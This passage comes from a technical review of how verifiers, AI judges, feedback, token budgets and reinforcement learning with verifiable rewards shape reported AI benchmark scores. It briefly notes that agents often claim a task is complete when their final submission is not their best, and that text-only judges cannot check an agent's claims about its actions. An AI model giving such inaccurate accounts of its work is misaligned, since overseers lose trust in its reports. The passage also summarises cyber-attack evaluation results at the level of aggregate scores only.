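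The two findings are compatible. Correct programs always passed in this setup, so by the odds formula in the last section, passing multiplies the odds that a program is correct by about 67 for Vicuna-7B and about 3 for GPT-4o. Suppose a weak model has Vicuna's multiplier and is correct on 10% of attempts, while a strong model has GPT-4o's and is correct on 88%. Among programs that pass, 88% of the weak model's and 96% of the strong model's are correct. The tests contribute very little to the strong model's higher reliability.

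A developer who measured a test suite's error rate on last year's model would therefore overrate the suite when using it on this year's model. Iyengar recommends measuring the error rate again whenever the generator changes.

### Majority votes

A majority vote uses only the final answers. As the number of attempts increases, it settles on the answer the model is most likely to give. From then on, it solves exactly the problems where that answer is correct, no matter how many more attempts are added.

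On MATH, Iyengar found that majority voting over answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed near 43% while coverage reached 98%. So on more than half of the problems, the model sometimes found the correct answer but gave a particular wrong answer more often. Voting also requires answers that can be compared. Correct proofs or essays rarely match word for word, so a system has to group them in some other way before counting them.

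### Reward models and their thresholds

A reward model is a model trained to read a question and a candidate answer and return a numerical score. The system then either uses best-of-n selection or accepts every candidate that scores above a threshold.

Stronger generators also get more wrong answers past reward models, but here the cause is easier to remove than with pass-or-fail tests, which have no score threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared two Llama models on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted a larger share of wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter model than from the 8-billion one. When he instead set the threshold separately for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted a larger share of wrong answers from the larger model, about what chance would give. The larger model's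 answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong.

The right threshold also depends on the number of attempts. In one of Iyengar's data sets, a software agent wrote fixes for real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and a language model read each fix and estimated how likely it was to be correct. With a single run per bug, accepting only fixes with an estimate of at least 50% lowered the share of bugs resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected nearly a quarter of the correct fixes and there was no second run to replace them. With one attempt, a filter can never raise a score that counts "no answer" as a failure. It may still be useful if a wrong fix does more damage than no fix, a difference this score ignores. Iyengar's planning method used no filter for one run, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

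A selector that works well in one subject may be poor in another. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Weaver, which combines the scores of many unreliable verifiers into one. According to Iyengar, picking the candidate with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% on MATH-500, depending on the number of candidates, compared with about 81% for selection by AI judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reached only about 43%, while a single call to an AI judge reached 46% to 49%.

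### AI judges

An AI judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to judge whether an answer is correct. It usually sees only the text, so if an agent reports that it created a file, the judge may have no way to check.

Iyengar used verdicts from eight judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, the judges accepted an average of 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had accepted wrong answers independently at that 51% rate, only about 15% would have been accepted by that many, so the judges tend to accept the same wrong answers.

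This limits what a panel of judges can achieve. A majority vote makes each answer more likely to get the verdict that most judges would give it, which helps only if most of them are right. Iyengar proves that, with unlimited candidates, a vote lowers the accuracy of accepted answers exactly when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

On MATH-500, going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. The final score changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. The score rose by 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. Repeated calls to the same eight judges were therefore worth their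 cost on GPQA but not on MATH-500. Only a sample of answers with known correctness could have shown this difference.

### The gap in agents and in geometry

Agents, which use tools over many steps, are harder to judge than models that return a short answer. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, built General AgentBench from 496 tasks in seven existing benchmarks. They gave each agent the tools for every kind of task at once, as a general assistant would have, and ran five models up to four times per task.

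They then tried several ways of choosing among the runs without access to the correct answers. One was a majority vote. In another, the model compared two of its own runs, kept the one it judged better, compared that with the next, and so on. The table gives simple averages over the five models.

| Tasks | One run | Majority vote of four | Pairwise choice from four | Coverage with four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
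| Search | 19.1% | 25.1% | 24.2% | 29.7% |
| Coding | 16.8% | 26.3% | 25.2% | 30.0% |
| Reasoning | 38.0% | 50.1% | 42.7% | 58.7% |

Selection helped everywhere, but on reasoning, pairwise choice captured less than a quarter of the possible gain and did worse than a single run for two of the five models. Li and colleagues extended the experiment to 16 runs for two models on coding and tool use. Coverage kept rising, while the gains from voting flattened out. Pairwise choice improved faster than voting but remained below it.

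They also had each model, and separately GPT-5, judge runs one at a time. These results are harder to interpret because the scoring considered only correct runs, so a judge that accepted everything would have got a perfect score. The figures suggest GPT-5 rejected many correct runs. With one run per search task, DeepSeek-R1 was right on 20.1% of tasks, but GPT-5 recognised a correct answer on only 7.0%.

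The gap is wider in formal geometry. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) used 441 hard problems, including 406 that a specialised geometry solver had failed to solve. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for geometry wrote 16 solutions to each problem, each ending in a number. A single solution gave the correct number 24.2% of the time, and at least one of the 16 did for 68.9% of problems. Yue and Qu's best selector, a vote in which a trained verifier weights each solution, chose the correct number for 38.0% of problems, compared with 33.6% for a plain majority vote.

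Increasing the number of solutions from 8 to 16 raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but raised the selected score only from 37.9% to 38.0%. Most of the correct answers that the weighted vote missed appeared in few of the solutions. When the correct number appeared in three or more of the 16 solutions, the vote chose it 76% of the time. When it appeared only once, the vote chose it 5% of the time, slightly less often than picking a solution at random would. Taking the solution with the highest verifier score did better on these problems, at 15%, but did worse than the vote when the correct number was common. Voting gains little from extra attempts because the correct answers they add are mostly rare.

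### Have newer verifiers narrowed the gap?

Real verifiers have improved somewhat, mainly on software tasks. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved on the usual AI judge without training a new model. An ordinary judge outputs a whole-number score, so two runs often tie. The paper's method instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each.

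In one example, two runs had sped up a database query, but only one had properly checked that the results stayed the same. A judge scoring from 1 to 5 gave the two runs equal scores in 88 of 100 trials. The averaged score on a 20-level scale put the correct run ahead in 77 trials and the wrong one ahead in the other 23. Averaging 16 repeated judgements also helped, but with diminishing returns, which Kwok and colleagues attribute to errors that recur on the harder cases. Iyengar measured the same limit across different judges.

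The table below shows how much of the gap between single-attempt accuracy and coverage each selector closes, which is the measure Sunkaraneni and colleagues prefer. Picking at random closes none of the gap.

| Benchmark and generator | Attempts | Single attempt | Selected answer | Coverage | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal geometry, Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 24.2% | 38.0% | 68.9% | 31% |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
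| SWE-bench Verified, one run from each of three models | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |

The second and third rows come from Kwok and colleagues, and the last from Sunkaraneni and colleagues. The rows differ in tasks, models and numbers of attempts, so they can't be used to rank the selectors. But they show that a selector can be weak even when the gap on an easy benchmark is only a few points. In the third row, the selected answers beat the best of the three models used alone by only 1.4 points.

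Sun and colleagues went further in November 2026 by letting the verifier act. Their system works out what the task requires without seeing the agent's account of its work. It then inspects the files the agent left behind, runs checks and saves the evidence. They tested it on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with five recorded runs each. All five runs had passed on 50 tasks and all five had failed on three, so the choice of run could change the result on only 36.

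The new verifier succeeded on 30 of those 36, compared with 24 for Kwok and colleagues' method using the same underlying model. In two of the new verifier's six failures it accepted a wrong result, in two it rejected the only correct run because it interpreted the task too literally, and in two it could not run the decisive check. Sun and colleagues counted a success whenever a passing run ranked first, even in a tie, so a system that had to return one run might do worse. The verifier is also slow and relies on models to interpret the task.

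### What the gap means for evaluators

When Yue and Qu's system returns a single geometry answer, it is correct 38% of the time. Quoting its 69% coverage would make the system look nearly twice as useful as it is to someone who can't check the answers. A score for selected answers can also be too high if the method relied on the answer key. Emadi notes that some studies use the key to sort questions by difficulty before deciding how much computation to give each one.

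The 38% score understates what the model can do. On half of the problems the system got wrong, a correct number was among the 16 candidates, and a person with a reliable way to check answers could have found it. A low score with a poor selector is therefore weak evidence that a model is incapable.

A model can reach the correct number without solving the problem. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 check the reasoning in 195 solutions that ended in the correct number, without telling it which answers were correct. It judged that the given facts supported only 12 of them. It may have been too strict, since about 12% of its rejections involved details that the written description left open, but human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked. When Brown and colleagues made a similar check on school mathematics, more than 90% of the solutions had sound reasoning. An evaluator therefore needs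 to read some of the solutions with correct answers before treating coverage as hidden ability, especially for problems that the model rarely gets right.

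## How scores change with compute, feedback and repeated attempts

The selectors in the last section mostly chose among finished answers. An agent on a long task also checks, revises and discards work as it goes, so part of the selection happens within a single run. How much depends on how long the evaluator lets the run continue and what feedback the agent gets on its answers. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) varied both in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

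### The experiment

In the main experiment, six models each attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. Both companies have released stronger models since, so the differences between test conditions are now more informative than the scores. McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to twelve models.

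| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-written questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations, marked against doctors' criteria | 100 | 10 million |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 100 | 30 million |
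| AISI's capture-the-flag suite | Short, self-contained security exercises | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | One simulated attack on a company network, in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

The limits cover everything a model reads and writes during a run, and most are far higher than published evaluations allow. When a run's text outgrew the model's context window, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary the model wrote.

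On the five main benchmarks, each model had five runs per task without feedback and five with oracle feedback. In each run, it could submit up to 999 answers, and after each one a message invited it to refine the answer or try a different approach. Without feedback, the model was otherwise told only that its answer had been saved. With oracle feedback, the software reported whether each answer was correct and ended the run at the first correct one. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, it reported the points earned. A run also ended if another model judged that the last three or more answers were all the same. The two cybersecurity tests used only oracle feedback.

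### What the feedback adds

Without feedback, a model must judge whether its own answer is good enough. If it accepts the answer, it will probably submit it again, and the run ends. With oracle feedback, the answer key determines whether the answer is correct. The tasks, tools and token limits are the same in both conditions, so the difference in scores shows how much external checking adds to the model's own judgement.

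The table gives the rise in the share of solved runs between the first answer and the last, averaged over the six models.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success only for Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The effect on Humanity's Last Exam is very large. Their figures imply that about 24% of first answers were correct in both conditions, as expected, since feedback came only after the first answer. Further answers raised the share of solved runs to about 33% without feedback and 50% with it.

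The difference is much smaller on FrontierMath. One likely reason is that the models could run Python code to test an answer before submitting it, whereas they had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam. The models also made 90% of their gain within three answers on FrontierMath, compared with 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. With only twelve problems, though, the experiment could easily miss a modest effect.

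Feedback also gives the model information, because each answer marked wrong can be ruled out. This matters most when there are few possible answers. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam so that an agent couldn't try each option until it found the right one.

### The selector in the scoring rule

McFadyen and colleagues measured the 9.3-point gain without feedback by counting a run as solved if any of its answers was correct. This scoring rule acted as a perfect selector, so the gain may not be entirely the model's own work, even though the model was told nothing about its answers. A model that gets its second answer right and then settles on a wrong fourth one still receives full marks.

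Selection is perfect both with and without feedback, so the 16 points that feedback adds on Humanity's Last Exam can't come from picking better among the answers. They come from searching for longer or in better directions. Models often settle on an answer unless they are told it is wrong, in which case they look for another. Without feedback, 98% of runs on this benchmark ended because the model kept repeating itself.

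Scoring only the last answer would show more directly how well a model judges its own work. McFadyen and colleagues checked this in a secondary analysis of the runs without feedback, reported in a footnote without figures. Counting only the first or only the last answer lowered the solve rate on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. McFadyen and colleagues report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept correct answers once they had them. This can only apply to scoring the last answer, since the first answer alone scores 12.7 points lower there. In a small pilot, using a language model to select answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

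*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the same effect in longer work. It uses recorded runs from AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks, and FrontierSWE, a set of 34 software tasks. Both benchmarks grade an agent's submissions during the run and keep the best, so Zheng and colleagues could calculate what the results would have been under other rules, such as starting a new run whenever an agent stopped before its time was up.

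Restarting in this way and keeping the best submission from all the runs raised the score by 4.4 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE, compared with a single run. Restarting and keeping the last run's final submission lowered it by 7.7 and 8.6 points. The agents' work is the same in both cases, so choosing the best submission instead of the last one adds about 12 points on each benchmark.

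Zheng and colleagues also found that agents are poor judges of when they have finished. About two-thirds of AutoLab runs ended because the agent chose to stop, and in 87% of those the agent said in its final message that the task was complete. But the last submission before stopping was the run's best only 26% of the time. Other runs by the same model on the same task, with about the same score at that point, gained another 4.8 points by the deadline on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

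### What larger budgets add

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the full token limit with scores at the largest budget that published evaluations typically use. The average gain was 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath (from one million tokens to ten million) and 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam (from 64,000 to five million), but only 1.3 on Terminal-Bench and 0.3 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench.

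These averages combine results with and without feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, so nearly half of the gain with feedback depended on the answer key.

AISI's blog post *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports a gain of about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. This seems to contradict the same institute's software figures, mainly because the two measure from different starting points. Published evaluations limit Terminal-Bench runs by time and SWE-Bench Pro runs by the number of turns. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits into roughly 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens for Terminal-Bench and 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, and measured the gain from the top of each range. The blog post measures it from one million tokens. Most of the improvement on software tasks therefore comes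 between one million tokens and the higher published limits, and very little comes after that.

The post and the paper also seem to use percentages differently. The post gives a gain of about 22% for mathematics and academic tasks, but in the paper neither FrontierMath nor Humanity's Last Exam scores rose by more than 12 points over a range at least as wide. The FrontierMath score rose from 50.8% to 62.5%, which is 11.7 points, or 23% of the starting score. The post's figures are probably relative increases, which would make its 25% gain for software about 13 points.

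McFadyen and colleagues calculated the scores at smaller budgets from the same long runs, by noting how many tokens each run had used when it first reached a correct answer. METR warns that this matches the result of separate, shorter runs only if an agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. An agent that knows it has one million tokens may plan differently from one that knows it has ten million, even during the first million.

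### Cyber tasks and time horizons

The token budget has mattered most on security tasks. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported results from private tests by the institute and by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average run with the 50-million limit cost about $10, so almost anyone could afford the larger budget.

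Models need even more tokens to complete The Last Ones, a simulated company network described in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, and no model it tested succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that, with up to 100 million tokens, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The network is small and has no active defences, and the agent starts with access to it.

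Token limits also affect time horizons, a common way to summarise what a model can do. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, where length is how long a human expert needs. In its July post, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon on its capture-the-flag suite was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. For models from the preceding year, the upward trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

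The 14-hour estimate is unreliable because it is longer than any task in the suite. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Two months earlier, AISI said it kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon. The results strongly support a large difference in horizon between the two budgets, but they don't establish the exact length of the longer one.

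AISI offers an explanation for why these curves rise so smoothly. For each of 289 software and security tasks, it compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve the task with the time a human would need. Token use grew almost in proportion to human time. An agent needed millions of tokens for a task that would take a human an hour, and would need billions for one that would take a week. Raising the token budget therefore lets agents solve progressively longer tasks.

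Oracle feedback inflates results on Humanity's Last Exam, but it is probably less of a problem for the cyber results. Someone who breaks into a system and reaches the data usually knows it, so the evaluator's signal stands in for one that exists in real use. Someone answering an obscure question about ancient languages gets no such signal.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can get a better score by solving tasks that earlier models couldn't, by solving the same tasks more consistently, or by using fewer tokens so that more tasks fit within the limit. McFadyen and colleagues measured these three effects separately. They counted a task as solvable by a model if the model solved it in at least two runs. They defined reliability as the share of runs that solved such a task, and efficiency as the number of output tokens the successful runs used.

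The table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty, calculated from the regression coefficients.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| Capture-the-flag suite | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
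| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four, with substantial efficiency gains on security tasks. In a passage that METR quotes, Folkerts and colleagues attribute newer models' progress on simulated attacks to both better use of tokens and deeper specialist skill. McFadyen and colleagues' conclusion that progress came mainly from reach and reliability therefore fits the benchmarks as a group better than it fits security.

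Reach and reliability are also harder to separate than the table suggests. A model that solves a task on one attempt in ten has only an 8% chance of solving it at least twice in five runs. If the next model solves the same task half the time, its chance is 81%. The task will probably appear to be newly within reach, although the first model could already solve it and the second is only more reliable. Requiring two successful runs keeps out lucky successes, but it also means that some of the measured gain in reach must be a gain in reliability.

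In its July post, AISI argues that newer models gain more from additional compute than older ones. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that newer models scored higher at any budget and could make use of larger budgets, but found no consistent trend in the gain per token. In McFadyen and colleagues' detailed results, newer models' scores rose clearly faster with extra tokens on the capture-the-flag suite, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but there was little or no such pattern on the other three benchmarks.

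### One long run or several shorter ones

So far the extra tokens have gone into one long run (serial compute), but an evaluator can instead divide them among several independent runs (parallel compute). McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten runs with a tenth of the tokens each, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten runs do better |
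|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Ten short runs help a lot with questions that a model can answer in one step. When an agent has to build something over many steps, a run with too few tokens doesn't finish, so splitting the token budget across runs helps only when the budget is very large.

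The ten-run column reports coverage, which assumes a perfect selector chooses among the runs. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) had already interpreted similar gains in earlier models as a sign that a correct path exists and that better verification could find it. The single-run column also assumes a perfect selector, because any correct answer within the run counts. Both columns pool runs with and without feedback. McFadyen and colleagues justify this by noting that a model's first answer comes before any feedback, but their calculation also counts later answers. If it counted only first answers, the single-run figure for Humanity's Last Exam would be about 24% rather than 41.7%.

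Another problem with the HealthBench result is that a language model marks the answers imprecisely. When McFadyen and colleagues compared its marks with those of two stronger models, its errors averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale where full marks are 1. They argue that the errors cancel out. That is true for an average score, but not when one success in ten attempts is enough, because a single mark that is too high can produce a success, and low marks on the other attempts don't cancel it.

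For this comparison, an answer passed if its mark was at least 0.38. With marking errors of that size, an answer that deserved 0.20 would pass about 23% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass 92% of the time if the errors were independent. The errors tend to fall on the same questions, which weakens this effect, but some of the 28-point gain may still come from marking errors. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable, because the marking model accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers there.

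Newer models gained less from parallel runs on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, give a simple formula that helps explain this. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N runs is

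μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one run, about 1.5 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred. The first term is what the generator does on a typical run and the second is what selection adds. A model that does well every time has a high μ and a small σ, so selection has little to work with. Wang and colleagues found this with GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model whose scores varied little from run to run.

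On one of their tasks, a machine-learning problem with a maximum score of 100, a single agent based on the smaller Qwen3.8-27B averaged 52.1, with a standard deviation of 11.8. The formula predicts a score of 70 for the best of ten agents, and the measured score was 69.1. Selection therefore added about 17 points, or a quarter of the score. Extra time added almost nothing, with the average rising from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve.

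Ten agents that could read each other's notes did better still, with an average of 79.0. A team's score is the best verified submission by any of its members, so even the mean for one team includes the effect of selection, and the improvement is not purely a gain in generation.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to measure when a long run stops being worthwhile. Suppose one system keeps the best of n independent attempts and another keeps the best of m. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first system wins with probability n/(n + m), or odds of n to m. On the Elo scale used in chess, odds of ten to one equal 400 points. Repeated independent attempts therefore gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, on any task with a continuous score. A long run that gains faster than this is benefiting from its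 earlier work. If it gains more slowly, starting afresh would be better.

Liu and colleagues ran four commercial coding agents on 14 open-ended tasks with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Several agents beat the 400-point line at first, but all of them were below it at the largest budgets. On one packing puzzle, performance fell below the line at 38 million tokens, which suggested dividing 100 million tokens among three runs. Three runs beat one long run by 264 Elo points and ten short runs by 355, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues suspect that an agent commits to an approach early and then keeps refining it.

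This doesn't conflict with the finding that newer models gain less from parallel runs. The inflection point may come later for them, and McFadyen and colleagues stopped at 30 million tokens on their main benchmarks. The studies also differ in what they score. Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which a program can grade every submission, so choosing the best of several runs only requires comparing their scores. On tasks without such a program, extra runs help only to the extent that the available selector can identify the better ones.

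### Is checking one's own work generation or selection?

Suppose a model writes a proof, finds a gap, discards it and writes a better proof, all before it replies. One could call the whole process generation, because the user makes one request, receives one proof and needs no answer key. The model can also check its work this way on new tasks, where a benchmark's tests aren't available.

There is also evidence that training a model on examples of checking can improve its generation. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Some solutions stopped at the first answer, while others re-examined it several times. Training on solutions with six answers instead of one raised final accuracy by about 4 points, and almost all of the gain (3.75 points) came from better first answers.

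Self-checking can arguably be called selection because it has the same parts as any other system with a filter. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) models a self-checking system as a generator with a verifier inside. Its central theorem shows that checking raises accuracy if the verifier's two error rates stay within certain bounds, and that the verifier need not be strong.

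Distinguishing generation from selection also helps a developer decide what to fix, as it did with the programming models in the first section. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain from feedback suggests that a better checker could help by keeping the models from settling on an answer too soon. A developer who treated self-checking as an inseparable part of the generator would miss this possibility.

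Experiments can measure how much self-checking contributes, and for simple reasoning the amount looks small. Kang and colleagues studied eight open models on five sets of mathematics problems. They identified every point where a model reached a possible answer and compared the first answer with the last. More than 90% of the later passages left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong answer. The rechecking used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

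That probably understates the role of checking, for two reasons. First, Kang and colleagues counted only what came after a complete answer, so if a model caught a mistake partway through its first attempt, they credited the correction to that attempt. Second, their models worked from text alone. An agent that can run a program gets new information when the program crashes, while a model rereading its own algebra must rely on the same judgement that produced it. AISI likewise reports that extra compute helps most where agents can check their work, for example by running code.

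An evaluator who records every answer in a run without feedback can use three measures to separate generation from selection. The share of first answers that are correct is the closest measure of generation alone. The difference in score between the first and last answers shows how much the model's own checking and revision added, which can be negative, as the HealthBench runs suggest. The difference in score between the last answer and the best one shows how much a perfect outside selector would add. All three can be calculated from the same runs.

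These scores are not enough to classify a check that uses outside information. An agent that writes and runs its own tests has made its own selector and can do so again on the next job, whereas one that runs a client's test suite relies on the client's work and could score lower without it. Both would appear in the records as a model checking its work, so an evaluator would need to remove the client's tests and rerun the task to tell how much of the score depended on them.

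## When selection happens during training

Selection can also happen before anyone tests or uses a model. Developers have a model attempt thousands of problems, check the answers with a program, and adjust the model to favour the kind of answer that passed. An evaluator who later measures the model's single-attempt success rate doesn't see this selection, even though it produced much of the improvement.

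### From accepted answers to first attempts

The usual name for this method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It often starts from a base model, which has so far learned only to predict text. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, set out the steps of GRPO, a common version:

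1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, often eight.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's "advantage".
4. The algorithm changes the model's parameters slightly, so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

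The adjusted model then writes the next group. If one of the eight answers is correct, it gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

AlphaCode also had a generator and a verifier, but it used the verifier to choose which programs to submit, without updating the model. RLVR uses the result of the check to update the model's parameters, so outputs like those that passed during training become more likely on the model's first attempt.

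Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each training step used 32 questions, with eight answers per question. After 200 steps, the single-attempt success rate on questions kept out of training rose from 21.4% to 47.0% in one run and from 22.9% to 50.3% in another.

The verifier can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes writes one, and how often it did depended heavily on the prompt. With no worked examples in the prompt, the base model answered only 0.08% of questions correctly. At that rate, all eight answers are wrong in 99.4% of groups, so only about 40 of the 6,400 groups in a 200-step run would teach the model anything. Hou trained with three worked examples in the prompt, which raised the rate to 18.3% and the share of useful groups to about 80%.

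### The effect on a single task

Some versions of the method include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, give the quantity to maximise as

average reward − β × D(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability distribution over answers, π is the trained model's, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A larger β increases the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

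To find the best π, take the starting distribution, multiply each answer's probability by exp(reward/β), and divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the quantity above gives β log Z − β × D(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

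With rewards of 1 and 0, the probability of each correct answer is multiplied by exp(1/β) and that of each wrong answer by 1, before both are divided by Z. If the starting model solves a task with probability p, the trained model's odds of success are therefore

exp(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

The odds formula for verifiers, (τ/f) × p/(1 − p), has the same form. If β is about 0.22, the multiplier is 99. One answer from the trained model is then as likely to be correct as an answer from the starting model accepted by a verifier that is 99 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one.

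| Success rate before training | After multiplying the odds by 99 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| One in a million | About one in 10,000 |
| One in a billion | About one in 10 million |

The odds of success rose by the same factor on both tasks, but someone who tried each task once before and once after training would probably say that the model had learned to solve the 1% task and still couldn't solve the one-in-a-billion task.

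### What the derivation leaves out

The formula's most important omission is learning carried over from easier tasks. It treats each task separately, but all tasks share the model's parameters. Suppose a hard problem requires ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It then solves the whole problem once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems multiplies the odds on each step by 99, each step succeeds 92% of the time and the whole problem about 42% of the time. If training instead rewarded only complete solutions to the hard problem, and multiplied the odds of a complete solution by 99, the success rate would still be near one in a hundred million.

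Real training also never computes the optimum, because the model learns only from the answers it writes. Hou's 200 steps produced only 51,200 answers, so a success with a one-in-a-billion chance per answer would almost certainly not appear among them.

The penalty is also often weak or absent. With no penalty, the formula puts no limit on the multiplier, and the best possible model would solve every task that the starting model could solve at all. Even β = 0.001, a value from one of the experiments below, would give a multiplier of exp(1000) if training reached the optimum. In practice, the limit comes mostly from what the model samples and how long training lasts.

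Finally, under the formula the odds of success rise on every task, so coverage should rise at any number of attempts. In many experiments, coverage falls when the number of attempts is large, which the derivation can't explain.

### One verifier, two uses

Hou tested whether a bad verifier does as much harm in training as it does when picking answers, as one might expect if training is a form of selection. To do this, Hou damaged one verifier and used it for both jobs.

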